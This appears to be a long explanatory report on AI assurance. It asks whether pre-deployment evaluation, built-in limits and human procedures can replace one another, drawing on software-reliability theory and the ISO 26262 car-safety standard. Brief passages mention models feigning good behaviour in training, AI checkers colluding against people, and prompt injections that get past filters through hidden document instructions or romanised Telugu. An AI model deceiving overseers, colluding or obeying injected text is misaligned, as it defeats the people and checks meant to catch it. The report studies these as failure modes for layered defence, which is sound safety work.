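# Can evaluation, system design and organisational process replace one another in AI assurance?

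## Three kinds of safeguard, and what it means for one to replace another

AI assurance is the practice of establishing and maintaining justified confidence in an AI system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, defines assurance as sufficient grounds for confidence that a system will do what its users intend, within a stated scope and throughout its life, without creating unacceptable risks. Banks, hospitals and public agencies that use AI in regulated work seek those grounds in three ways. They assess the system before using it, build limits into it, and put people and procedures in place around it.

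Often one of these safeguards is weak or missing. A vendor may refuse to allow outside testing of its model, or an office may have too few staff to review the system's output. Managers and regulators then have to decide whether extra effort on the others can make up for it, and the published advice conflicts.

A *prospective safeguard* is an assessment made before deployment to inform whether and how an organisation uses the system, such as testing, external review or validation (a check that a model suits its purpose). An *architectural safeguard* is a limit or check inside the system that acts while it runs, such as a restriction on which files it can open, a layer of fixed rules that its outputs must pass, or a fallback to a simpler method. An *organisational safeguard* is a control that people carry out through procedures, such as human review, approval of changes, monitoring or incident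 response.

### The lender

The example used throughout is a lender that rents access to a large language model, a program that generates text, which runs on the vendor's servers. The model reads each loan application and its supporting documents, then recommends whether to approve it. A loan officer makes the decision. If the officer follows bad recommendations, creditworthy applicants may go without loans, borrowers may take on debts they cannot repay, or the lender may refuse one ethnic group more often than applicants' finances justify. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, lists biased lending recommendations among the harms that shape people's opportunities without anyone noticing.

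The lender's prospective safeguard is a trial before launch on several thousand old applications with known outcomes, including pairs that differ only in the applicant's name. Its architectural safeguards are built into the system. The model has no credentials for the payment system, so it can recommend a loan but cannot pay one out. A rule layer in ordinary code blocks any recommendation to approve a loan if repayments would exceed a fixed share of income. If the model's output is garbled, the application goes to the lender's old scorecard. The organisational safeguards are an officer who reads the file behind every recommended refusal, a committee that approves changes to the model's instructions, and an analyst who compares refusal rates across groups each month.

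The lender rents its model, and Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update a model's weights, safety layers and standing instructions after release. The system somebody inspected may therefore differ from the one that runs a week later. The lender's trial is evidence about the version the vendor was serving at the time.

### Other divisions, and controls that straddle them

Other authors divide the field differently. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the safety of language models that plan and act through software tools, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) sort safeguards by time: before deployment, during training, at runtime and after the event. Their training category fits the three kinds only loosely, because training changes the model's own tendencies without adding a separate check on them. (A lender that rents its model has little say in the training anyway.)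 Chaturvedi and colleagues divide safeguards into technical controls, human oversight, organisational governance and documentation, which splits up much of what this report calls organisational.

Monitoring is hard to classify in every scheme. The lender's analyst follows a procedure, but she can compare only what the system has logged, and an engineer had to build the log. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, groups monitoring with risk mitigation and treats risk assessment separately, while Chaturvedi and colleagues treat continuous monitoring as spanning all their layers. The same difficulty arises in a worked example in Koch (2026), *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, which requires that staff can trace and replay every action a purchasing agent takes. Koch assigns this requirement to two layers because the actions must be recorded while the agent runs and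 reviewed later. His approval gate for purchases above 5,000 euros also combines two kinds of safeguard, since software halts the order and a person releases it.

Because of this overlap, a lender that increases its monitoring to make up for a poor rule layer still depends on instruments inside the same system, though it may think it has moved from one kind of safeguard to another. If the log omits the cases that the rule layer mishandles, the analyst will miss them.

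### Layers, holes and arguments

Engineers of hazardous systems rarely rely on a single safeguard. *Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the aim as an architecture in which no single failure can cause an accident. In the usual analogy, from the psychologist James Reason, safeguards are like slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

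How often the holes line up depends on what causes them. The lender's rule layer and its loan officer might both rely on an income figure that the model took from a payslip. If the model misreads the payslip, the rule passes the loan and the officer may too. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance that covers autonomous vehicles, recommends diverse components so that each needs less trust, and warns designers not to assume that failures are independent.

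A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is one kind of assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) divides an assurance case into three elements: top-level claims, an argument for them, and the evidence for that argument. A manufacturer can build its own case on those of its suppliers, so the lender could in principle use one from its vendor. Setting out the argument this way also shows where one safeguard is being used in place of another. If the lender has no trial results, it must support the part of the argument that needed them with something else, or claim less.

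### Stopping harm and informing decisions

A filter stops harm directly, whereas an assessment does so only through the decisions it informs. Some invented figures show the difference.

Suppose that the lender handles 10,000 applications a month and that the model makes a harmful recommendation in 200 of them. A filter catches 150. Its *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that a safeguard fails to stop, is therefore 25 per cent, and 50 harmful recommendations get through. Suppose also that the lender ran a trial before launch and learned that 120 of the 200 would concern self-employed applicants, whose income the model reads badly. So far the trial has prevented nothing. The lender can now do one of four things:

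- refuse the system, which removes all 200 harmful recommendations together with whatever good the system would have done;
- restrict it, by sending self-employed applicants straight to an officer, which leaves 80 harmful recommendations, of which the filter at the same miss rate lets through 20 (setting aside the officers' own mistakes);
- repair it, perhaps with new instructions for reading tax returns, and run the trial again;
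- approve it unchanged, in which case 50 get through, exactly as if the trial had never taken place.

An assessment is therefore useful only to the extent that it changes decisions. If the results of a thorough trial go to a manager who cannot delay the launch, the trial has no effect on harm, and a favourable result could even increase it if the lender took the result as a reason to cut its reviewers. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *From 5G smart hospitals to 6G-enabled learning hospitals*, address this danger in the purchase of hospital technology. They want hospitals to set the criteria for modifying, pausing, withdrawing or expanding a system before deployment, so that the evidence informs those decisions.

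Safeguards of the same kind can reduce harm directly or indirectly. An officer who overturns a wrongful refusal stops that harm directly. The analyst's monthly comparison does not by itself protect applicants the lender has already refused. Like the trial, it helps only if someone acts on it, by pausing the system or reopening old files.

### Complement, substitute and compensating control

Writers on AI assurance often call safeguards complementary, a word with two easily confused meanings. The more common meaning is that the safeguards cover different failures. Qi and colleagues use it this way when they argue that no layer suffices alone because each deals with a different class of failure. The other meaning comes from economics, where two things are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. Koch gives an example, though without using the word, when he observes that a list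 of approved suppliers is much easier to enforce if the purchasing agent has access only to purchasing tools and holds limited credentials.

Safeguards can be complementary in one sense but not the other. The lender's block on payments and its officer's search for unfair refusals cover different failures, but tightening the block does not change how useful the officer's search is. The log and the analyst, by contrast, serve to detect the same failures, and each is nearly useless without the other.

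A *substitute* is a safeguard that can be strengthened to keep total risk the same when another is weakened or absent. In the invented figures, the trial and the restriction that followed from it cut harmful recommendations from 50 to 20 a month. A lender with no trial could reach the same 20 by improving its filter until the miss rate fell from 25 to 10 per cent. On that measure the better filter would replace the trial, but only if somebody could build it and show by testing that its miss rate was 10 per cent. That test would assess the filter, and it might be feasible where assessing the vendor's model is not.

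Much also depends on what "total risk" includes. If the lender adds every kind of harm into one sum, it can offset more discriminatory refusals with fewer unaffordable loans and call the result equal. Few regulators would accept that trade. Zhou and Wu use the term "non-compensatory" for decision gates, and their rule for hospitals is that large-scale investment should not go ahead while a safety-critical question remains unanswered. Under such a rule, a good score elsewhere can't make up for the unanswered question, even if it lowers the total risk.

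A *compensating control* is an extra safeguard that an organisation adopts because a required one is missing or incomplete. The lender might launch before its trial is finished and require a second officer to sign every refusal in the meantime. The term refers to why the control was adopted and doesn't imply that it works as well as the required one. Whether the second signature is also a substitute depends on how many wrongful refusals the second officer catches.

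### Three answers in the literature

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, argue that every kind is necessary. They synthesised twenty-four sources on agentic AI, fifteen research papers and nine official standards or frameworks, and arranged the material in four layers that they call "complementary rather than substitutable". Evaluation measures what the system did. Governance sets out what it should do. Orchestration, the software that handles an agent's tools and permissions as it runs, determines what the system may do now, and assurance (in a narrower sense than the one above) supplies the proof afterwards. They say the layers cannot replace one another because each addresses a different question. For the lender, a trial can show how often the model refuses self-employed applicants, but somebody has to decide how often is too often. A policy setting that limit blocks nothing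 until a rule in the software applies it, and without a record nobody can later show that the rule was applied.

Koch and Wellbrock add a test for which requirements software can enforce. A requirement is a candidate for a runtime check only if the system can observe the event before it takes effect, the rule is precise enough to automate, and there is still time to intervene. If one of these conditions fails but the evidence survives, the requirement should be checked in a later audit. The lender's cap on repayments easily meets all three conditions, but fair treatment of applicants does not, because people disagree about what it requires. On this view, the lender would still need human judgement about fairness, however much it improved the rule layer.

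They use an imaginary purchasing agent to illustrate that the layers are separate. In one version, the system doesn't check the supplier against the approved list at the moment it sends the order, so a valid-looking order goes to a supplier who is not on the list. In another, the agent waits for approval but keeps no record of who gave it, so nobody can prove the purchase was sound, even if it was. In a third, a rule is so coarse that it blocks a legitimate emergency purchase.

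Koch and Wellbrock's argument is about functions. They chose their sources for the role each could play in the framework, coded them by hand and ran no experiment. They establish the first sort of complementarity, that the layers do different jobs. Two safeguards with different jobs can still trade off in the number of harms that get through, as the trial and the filter did above, but Koch and Wellbrock didn't measure whether the layers do. They also accept that some requirements, such as the ability to replay an agent's actions, span layers.

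In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2024) would rely mainly on system design. Conventional assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI and guard it with simpler components, some of which engineers can assure by established methods.

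US banking regulators let banks temporarily use a model without an assessment, within limits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal agencies, covers the models that banks use. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank should generally validate a model before first use, but may use it unvalidated if the business need is urgent and appropriate compensating controls are in place. The agencies allow this because they tie the rigour of validation to a model's complexity and importance, and accept that a bank sometimes cannot wait. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so the lender with its rented language model could apply the same reasoning but could not rely on the exception.

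## What probability theory says about combined safeguards

A bank that runs an unvalidated model behind compensating controls relies on those controls not to miss the same cases. Probability theory can't determine how often they will, but it shows what that frequency depends on and what evidence would establish it.

### Two checks and their correlation

Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other, the *joint miss rate* (the share of harmful cases that both miss) is 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. Of the 200 harmful recommendations that the lender's model makes each month, 2 would get through.

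Statisticians measure the link between two yes-or-no outcomes with a correlation coefficient, φ (phi). It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both checks miss exactly the same cases. For checks with miss rates p1 and p2,

joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2)).

With both miss rates at 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09. A φ of 0.4 then adds 0.036 to the 0.01 expected under independence, giving a joint miss rate of 4.6 per cent. About 9 harmful recommendations get through instead of 2. The second check misses 46 per cent of the cases that the first check missed.

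A second check can be useless even when φ is moderate. Suppose one check misses 10 per cent of harmful cases and the other misses 2 per cent. The joint miss rate cannot exceed 2 per cent, so φ cannot exceed about 0.43. At that value, the worse check misses every harmful case that the better one misses, so it adds nothing. The lender can find out whether this is happening only by running both checks on the same harmful cases and counting those that both miss.

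Writers on AI often multiply miss rates anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) does so with invented figures for the layers around a language model. If a malicious prompt gets past the model 40 per cent of the time, an input filter 30 per cent and an output filter 50 per cent, it gets past all three 6 per cent of the time. An instruction hidden in a retrieved document is harder to stop because the document does not pass through the input filter. Adding that filter cuts the attack's success only from 80 to 76 per cent.

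Darapaneni and colleagues then explain where the multiplication goes wrong. An input that fools a model will probably fool a second model from the same family. If two filters cannot parse Telugu typed in Latin letters, both will miss an attack written that way. When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

### Why separately built checks fail together

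*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that having teams write the same program separately does not guarantee that their mistakes will be unrelated. Engineers had once assumed it would, and hoped to make flight software reliable by running several separately written versions and using the majority output.

Imagine all the programs that people might write to one specification. On any given input, some share of them would fail. Call that share θ, the difficulty of the input. If the engineers pick two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

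joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is equally difficult. So separately developed programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are harder than others.

For the lender, suppose 90 per cent of harmful recommendations are easy to spot, and one type of check misses 5 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because they concern people with foreign tax returns, and the check misses 55 per cent of those. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent. Two such checks, built separately, would both miss the same 0.25 per cent of the easy cases and 30.25 per cent of the hard ones, for a joint miss rate of 3.25 per cent. That is more than three times the 1 per cent that would be expected if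 the checks failed independently, and gives a φ of 0.25.

Hard cases make up 93 per cent of those joint misses. A third check of the same type lowers the joint miss rate to about 1.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if the checks were independent, and each further check removes less than half of the remaining misses. The lender would probably gain more by identifying the hard cases and treating them differently than by adding more checks.

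The size of the effect depends on how widely difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent for fair coins. In their software example, difficulty varies much more relative to its average. Each program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the engineers want a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but under the model 17 are needed. Nobody had measured the spread of difficulty, so Eckhardt and Lee chose one that seemed plausible.

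Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of possible programs fail on a given input, a majority vote of three fails on it about 65 per cent of the time and a majority vote of five about 68 per cent. A lender that polled several language models on each application could run into this problem. If it instead let any one of three models stop an application, a bad application would get through only if all three missed it, which would happen 22 per cent of the time at the same 60 per cent failure rate. But this rule also causes more false alarms. In Darapaneni and colleagues' hypothetical system, two filters, either of which can block a request, wrongly stop 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

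Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe shared failures, because the chance of one changes from input to input. Their result is also an average over many possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. The theory is therefore a reason for the lender to test its own two checks together, but it can't replace that test.

### Checks that err in different places

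Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, so that an input might be hard for one method and easy for the other. The variance then gives way to a covariance, a measure of how far the two difficulties rise and fall together:

joint failure rate = pA·pB + covariance of θA and θB.

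The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer cases than independent checks would. Suppose half the harmful recommendations involve scanned paper and half involve unusual employment. Check A misses 2 per cent of the first half and 18 per cent of the second, while check B does the reverse. Each misses 10 per cent on average, but together they miss only 0.36 per cent.

Debugging can reduce such differences. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models programs that improve as their developers test them. Testing makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. If the lender tunes both checks on the same few hundred old applications, it may remove the errors that one check makes and the other would have caught, while leaving the errors that both share.

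John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. As the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version of a program from the same requirements, and every version went through a million automated tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded, with many caveats, that the assumption of independent errors did not hold for that problem. Because the programmers shared one set of requirements, the experiment is more relevant to Eckhardt and Lee's case than to methods chosen to be different.

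Littlewood and Rushby think that engineers have read this evidence too pessimistically (*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, 2012). Knight and Leveson's results also show that, on average, several versions can be considerably more reliable than one. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls and has apparently had no critical failure where the diversity applies. But engineers have no way to tell how much diversity has helped a particular system without operating it for years.

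### A tested channel beside a simple one

Engineers cannot safely multiply the failure rates of two systems to estimate how often both will fail together, so Littlewood and Rushby looked for two numbers that they could multiply. The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, and its developers had to show only that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim that its design has no faults might be credible.

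Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The *probability of failure on demand* of A, written pA, is the chance that A fails when something calls on it. B is "perfect" if it will never fail critically, however long it runs, and pB is the probability that B is not perfect. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
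2. B is either perfect or imperfect whatever demand arrives, so once pA and pB are known, the chance that A fails and B is imperfect is exactly pA × pB.
3. An imperfect B would still handle many demands. Assuming that it fails whenever A does can only overstate the danger, so pA × pB is an upper limit on the system's failure rate.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect (an invented figure), the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The calculation combines evidence about A from testing and operating experience with evidence about B from a formal specification, a mathematical proof and a simple design.

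The conditions are strict. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues restate the most important one in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*: channel B must be simple enough that it could be perfect. They also consider a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is minute but not zero. Perfection must be defined by the harm itself rather than by the detailed written requirements, which may be wrong. Each channel must also be able to put the system into a safe state by itself, with as little machinery as possible joining the two.

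The lender's rule layer looks like a good candidate for B, provided it gets its income data from a source other than the model, such as a payroll record. The layer is a few lines of code, and an engineer could prove that it never passes an approval whose repayments exceed the set share of recorded income. But if the model supplied the income figure, the proof would not show whether the borrower can afford the loan. Littlewood and Rushby mention a similar weakness in an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, where a poor algorithm for filtering sensor readings had no diverse backup.

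The lender also has no fully safe state. A needless reactor shutdown costs money, but refusing a loan may itself be the harm. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unwanted activations separately for this sort of reason.

Where the conditions hold, good design reduces the testing that the complex part needs by moving some of the assessment to the simple part, where proof is feasible. Rushby's later proposal with Bloomfield to guard AI with simpler components follows the same pattern.

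### When one safeguard raises the value of another

Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes extra units of the other less valuable, and complements if it makes them more valuable. Independent filters are substitutes in this sense. Suppose the lender's second filter misses half of the harmful cases that reach it. Cutting the first filter's miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent then prevents 10 harmful recommendations a month out of 200. If the second filter misses only 10 per cent, the same improvement prevents 2. The proportional effect is the same, since the improvement halves the remaining harm in both cases. This may be why people disagree about whether two filters "complement" each other.

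The log and the analyst, by contrast, are complements. Suppose an analyst improves from spotting 40 per cent of the logged wrongful refusals to spotting 80 per cent. If the log records 90 per cent of all wrongful refusals, the analyst finds another 36 per cent of the total. If the log records only 10 per cent, the analyst finds another 4 per cent.

A trial that shows where errors fall is a complement to the safeguard it directs. Suppose that self-employed people make up 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants and account, as before, for 120 of the 200 harmful recommendations. Suppose also that officers always notice the harm when they give an application a second reading. The number caught then depends on how many second readings the lender can afford:

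| Second readings a month | Caught if chosen at random | Caught if the trial guides the choice | Gain from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

More review makes the trial more valuable up to 1,000 readings, and less valuable after that. A lender that rereads every application gains nothing from knowing where the errors lie, so complete and accurate review could replace the trial for this purpose. A lender that can reread only a twentieth of its applications would lose most of the benefit if it skipped the trial.

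Economists have asked a similar question about safety regulation, which requires precautions before anyone is harmed, and legal liability, which makes firms pay afterwards. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), firms under liability alone take too little care if they could not pay for the harm they might cause or expect to escape a lawsuit. Under regulation alone, a regulator who cannot see each firm's risk sets one standard, which is too strict for some firms and too lax for others. It is often best in this model to use both. The best standard is then lower than it would be under regulation alone, because liability leads riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires.

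Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that firms may take too little care when they are unsure what a court will count as negligent, and that a minimum standard set in advance can correct this. They too would set the standard lower when it is combined with liability than when it is used alone.

In both models, liability replaces part of prior regulation, but the rest is still needed. They are models of incentives, so they apply to the lender only by analogy. The lender's trial might reasonably be less exhaustive if applicants could easily get a wrongful refusal reversed, but this does little for people who never learn that their refusal was wrong.

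### What a clean test run establishes

If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes all of n random tests is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n when n is large. After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1 per cent. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than one time in twenty.

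By this rule, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, like the one for Sizewell's primary system. They would need 300,000 to support the figure of 1 in 100,000 from the two-channel example by testing alone.

The rule assumes that test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use, that the system stays the same, and that the tester can recognise a failure. The lender has trouble with all three, because its applicants may change, its vendor may update the model, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The rule also applies separately to each group, so if a tenth of 3,000 clean tests concern self-employed applicants, the limit on the failure rate for that group is 1 per cent.

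Testing two checks together takes much more data than testing each alone. About 30 harmful cases without a miss are enough to show that a check misses fewer than 10 per cent. If two checks each achieve this and their misses are independent, multiplying the rates gives a joint miss rate below 1 per cent. To show this without assuming independence, the lender would need about 300 harmful cases, none of which got past both checks. As one recommendation in 50 is harmful, that means a trial of roughly 15,000 applications instead of 1,500. The smaller trial is enough only if the lender assumes independence, and if neither check misses anything in that trial, it provides no information about whether their misses coincide.

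### One wrong assumption behind several checks

A lender that has run no trial has to guess its miss rates. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world, such as whether the next demand will defeat channel A, from uncertainty about the world, such as what A's failure rate is. More evidence reduces only the second kind.

Suppose the lender believes that each of its two checks misses 10 per cent of harmful cases if its applicants' documents resemble those the vendor used in development. It puts the chance that they don't at one in five, and guesses that each check would then miss 50 per cent. Suppose also that the two checks' misses are independent in each situation. The chance that both checks miss a harmful case is then 1 per cent if the documents are similar and 25 per cent if they aren't, which gives a weighted average of 5.8 per cent. If the lender instead averaged each check's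 miss rate first, it would get 18 per cent for each, and multiplying the two rates would give only 3.2 per cent.

The arithmetic is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, except that the state of the world varies instead of the difficulty of each case. As a result, the lender never experiences the average, because either 2 harmful recommendations get through every month or 50 do. A third check that rests on the same assumption lowers the average to 2.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the worse situation. A trial on the lender's own documents could reveal which situation it is in. Close monitoring after launch could too, but some applicants would be harmed first. Alternatively, the lender could add a safeguard that does not depend on the assumption, such as a cap on the number of loans it makes through the system.

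The two-channel bound has the same difficulty. An assessor who overrates channel A may overrate channel B for the same reason, so the two beliefs are linked and the assessor cannot just multiply their averages. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can still calculate a cautious figure from three estimates.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses among techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend. They begin with the two extremes. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together once in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. To judge where real techniques lie, they compared seven of them against seven conditions that might defeat them:

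- cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs;
- capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
- deception: models learn early in training to feign good behaviour;
- collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people;
- emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
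- judging: assessing a piece of work is not much easier than producing it;
- generalisation: good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it, in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours those they rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation |
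| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model does the rating, guided by written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, judging, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
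| Scientist AI | Developers build a system to explain and predict without pursuing goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit how companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Bad generalisation defeats every technique except Scientist AI, which few companies would adopt because its systems would probably be less capable.

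These entries are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call exploratory, and some are debatable. For example, they describe deception and collusion as problems for iterated amplification in their discussion, but mark it as vulnerable to neither in their table. Knowing that two techniques share a weakness is also not enough to estimate how often they fail together. Two techniques exposed to deception fail together only if deception arises and gets past both, and nobody knows how likely that is. The comparison is most useful as a list of assumptions that could fail for several techniques at once.

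Dung and Mai compare only seven methods, all of which act through training and design. They leave out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance controls, and suggest that these could be promising extra layers because they differ so much from the seven. That is plausible, but their comparison offers no evidence on whether a training method shares fewer weaknesses with an evaluation than with another training method.

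### Whether three layers are structurally required

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer, however well built, can make an AI agent safe, and that at least three are needed. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything, and rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The second uses sensor data to decide whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and keeps it out of a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls movement, for instance by limiting the force of the arm as it hands over a glass.

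The argument depends on when information becomes available. Nobody can confirm from the plan alone that a room is free, or from a snapshot of the room that the arm will not press too hard a minute later. Bensalem and colleagues therefore conclude that a system with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave one kind of safety unchecked or rebuild the three stages inside a single component.

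The robot is safe only if all three layers work, so for given failure rates it is safer when the layers tend to fail together. If each layer succeeds in 99 per cent of runs, the robot is safe in only 97 per cent when the failures never coincide, and in 99 per cent when they always do. This is why Bensalem and colleagues can say that using one language model in all three layers makes their safety estimates too pessimistic. By contrast, sharing a model would seriously weaken two filters that back each other up, because each would be less likely to catch what the other missed.

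They also claim that strengthening one layer never compensates for a gap in another, but their own arithmetic doesn't support this. Their simplest guarantee adds the three success rates and subtracts 2, so raising one rate from 97 to 99 per cent exactly offsets a fall from 99 to 97 per cent in another. However, the whole system can be no safer than its weakest layer. If the sensor layer succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, at least 10 per cent are unsafe however well the other two work.

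The proof that three layers are necessary depends heavily on its premises. It requires one check before the agent observes the world, another afterwards, and a third while it moves, which nearly amounts to assuming three layers. A counterexample is hard to imagine, because a single component that met all three requirements would count as three layers with hidden boundaries. Bensalem and colleagues say they do not claim that single-layer certification is impossible under every definition.

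The proof also assumes that the world can drift outside the approved conditions and that movement can go wrong even within them. The lender's model recommends loans and moves nothing, so it would have little need for the third layer. It would not need the second layer for payments either, because without credentials for the payment system it cannot pay out a loan in any state of the world. Removing an ability can therefore remove the need for a layer. Bensalem and colleagues reject such worst-case limits as too restrictive. They are right about a robot that has to move among people, but the lender's model never needed to make payments.

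The point about timing still holds despite these objections, and it limits what assessment before deployment can replace. A trial can estimate how often applicants take on new debts after sending in their documents, but only a check at the time of the decision can find out whether a particular applicant has. However, all three layers act while the agent runs, so the argument includes no comparison with prior evaluation or human procedures. The layers also depend on evaluation, since somebody has to re-estimate their success rates from new runs after every change to the underlying model.

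## How safety-engineering standards trade design against prior evidence

Long before language models existed, engineers were putting components into service with less evidence about them than they wanted. In the car, aircraft, chemical and nuclear industries, committees of engineers have written rules on how far a good design, a service record or a trained operator can make up for missing evidence.

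The rules record expert judgement, not the results of an experiment showing that two moderately well-built parts cause as few deaths as one very well-built part. Such an experiment would be hard to run because the accidents are so rare. The rules are useful because each committee had to state precisely what it would accept in exchange for what, and within what limits.

Most of them concern *systematic failures*, which come from a mistake in the specification, design or code. Every copy of the product contains the mistake, so a second copy gives no protection against it. The failure is systematic, for example, when the lender's model misreads a type of tax return. *Random hardware failures* come from wear or damage and usually affect one copy at a time.

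### Cars: two independent elements in place of one

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, gives each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm. Developers must specify, review and test most thoroughly at ASIL D. The category below A is QM (quality management), for which a company's ordinary quality process is enough.

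A team can reduce the rigour it owes on a part through *decomposition*. As Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* explains, Clause 5 of the standard's Part 9 lets the team split a requirement between two redundant elements at lower levels, provided that the elements are sufficiently independent. Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)* lists three ways to split ASIL D:

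- one element at ASIL D and one at QM;
- one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A;
- two at ASIL B.

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, every split of D adds up to 4. The sum is only a memory aid. The levels describe how carefully people must work, and nobody has shown that two elements at B fail together as rarely as a single element at D fails.

Suppose a car must never accelerate unless the driver asks it to. One element calculates how much power the engine should deliver. Another reads the pedal through its own sensor and cuts the fuel if the engine is delivering too much. Either element can prevent unintended acceleration on its own, as the rule requires, so the manufacturer can build both to ASIL B if it can show that they will not fail for the same reason. Its engineers have to look for anything the two share, such as a power supply, a sensor or a misread requirement. ISO (2018)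 puts this analysis of dependent failures in the same part of the standard as decomposition.

According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both elements inherit the original level if they are not independent enough. Partial independence therefore brings no reduction, and a manufacturer that split an ASIL D requirement would have to build two elements to ASIL D where it could have built one.

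Some obligations remain even after a valid decomposition. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by people who helped draft ISO 26262, explains that the method deals with systematic failures and was never meant to lower the levels that apply to random hardware failures. The team must also integrate the two elements and confirm the safety of the whole at the original level, so engineers label such an element "ASIL B(D)", with the original level in brackets. The paper also reports that companies were applying decomposition in different ways, some of which conflicted with the standard's intent.

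For AI, the most useful split is between ASIL D and quality management (QM). A manufacturer can develop a learned component under ordinary quality management if a conventional element, built to the full ASIL D, can prevent the harm on its own. The manufacturer then can't claim any safety credit for the learned component. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 Part 9 is still the published one, although ISO closed comments on a working draft of its replacement in March 2026.

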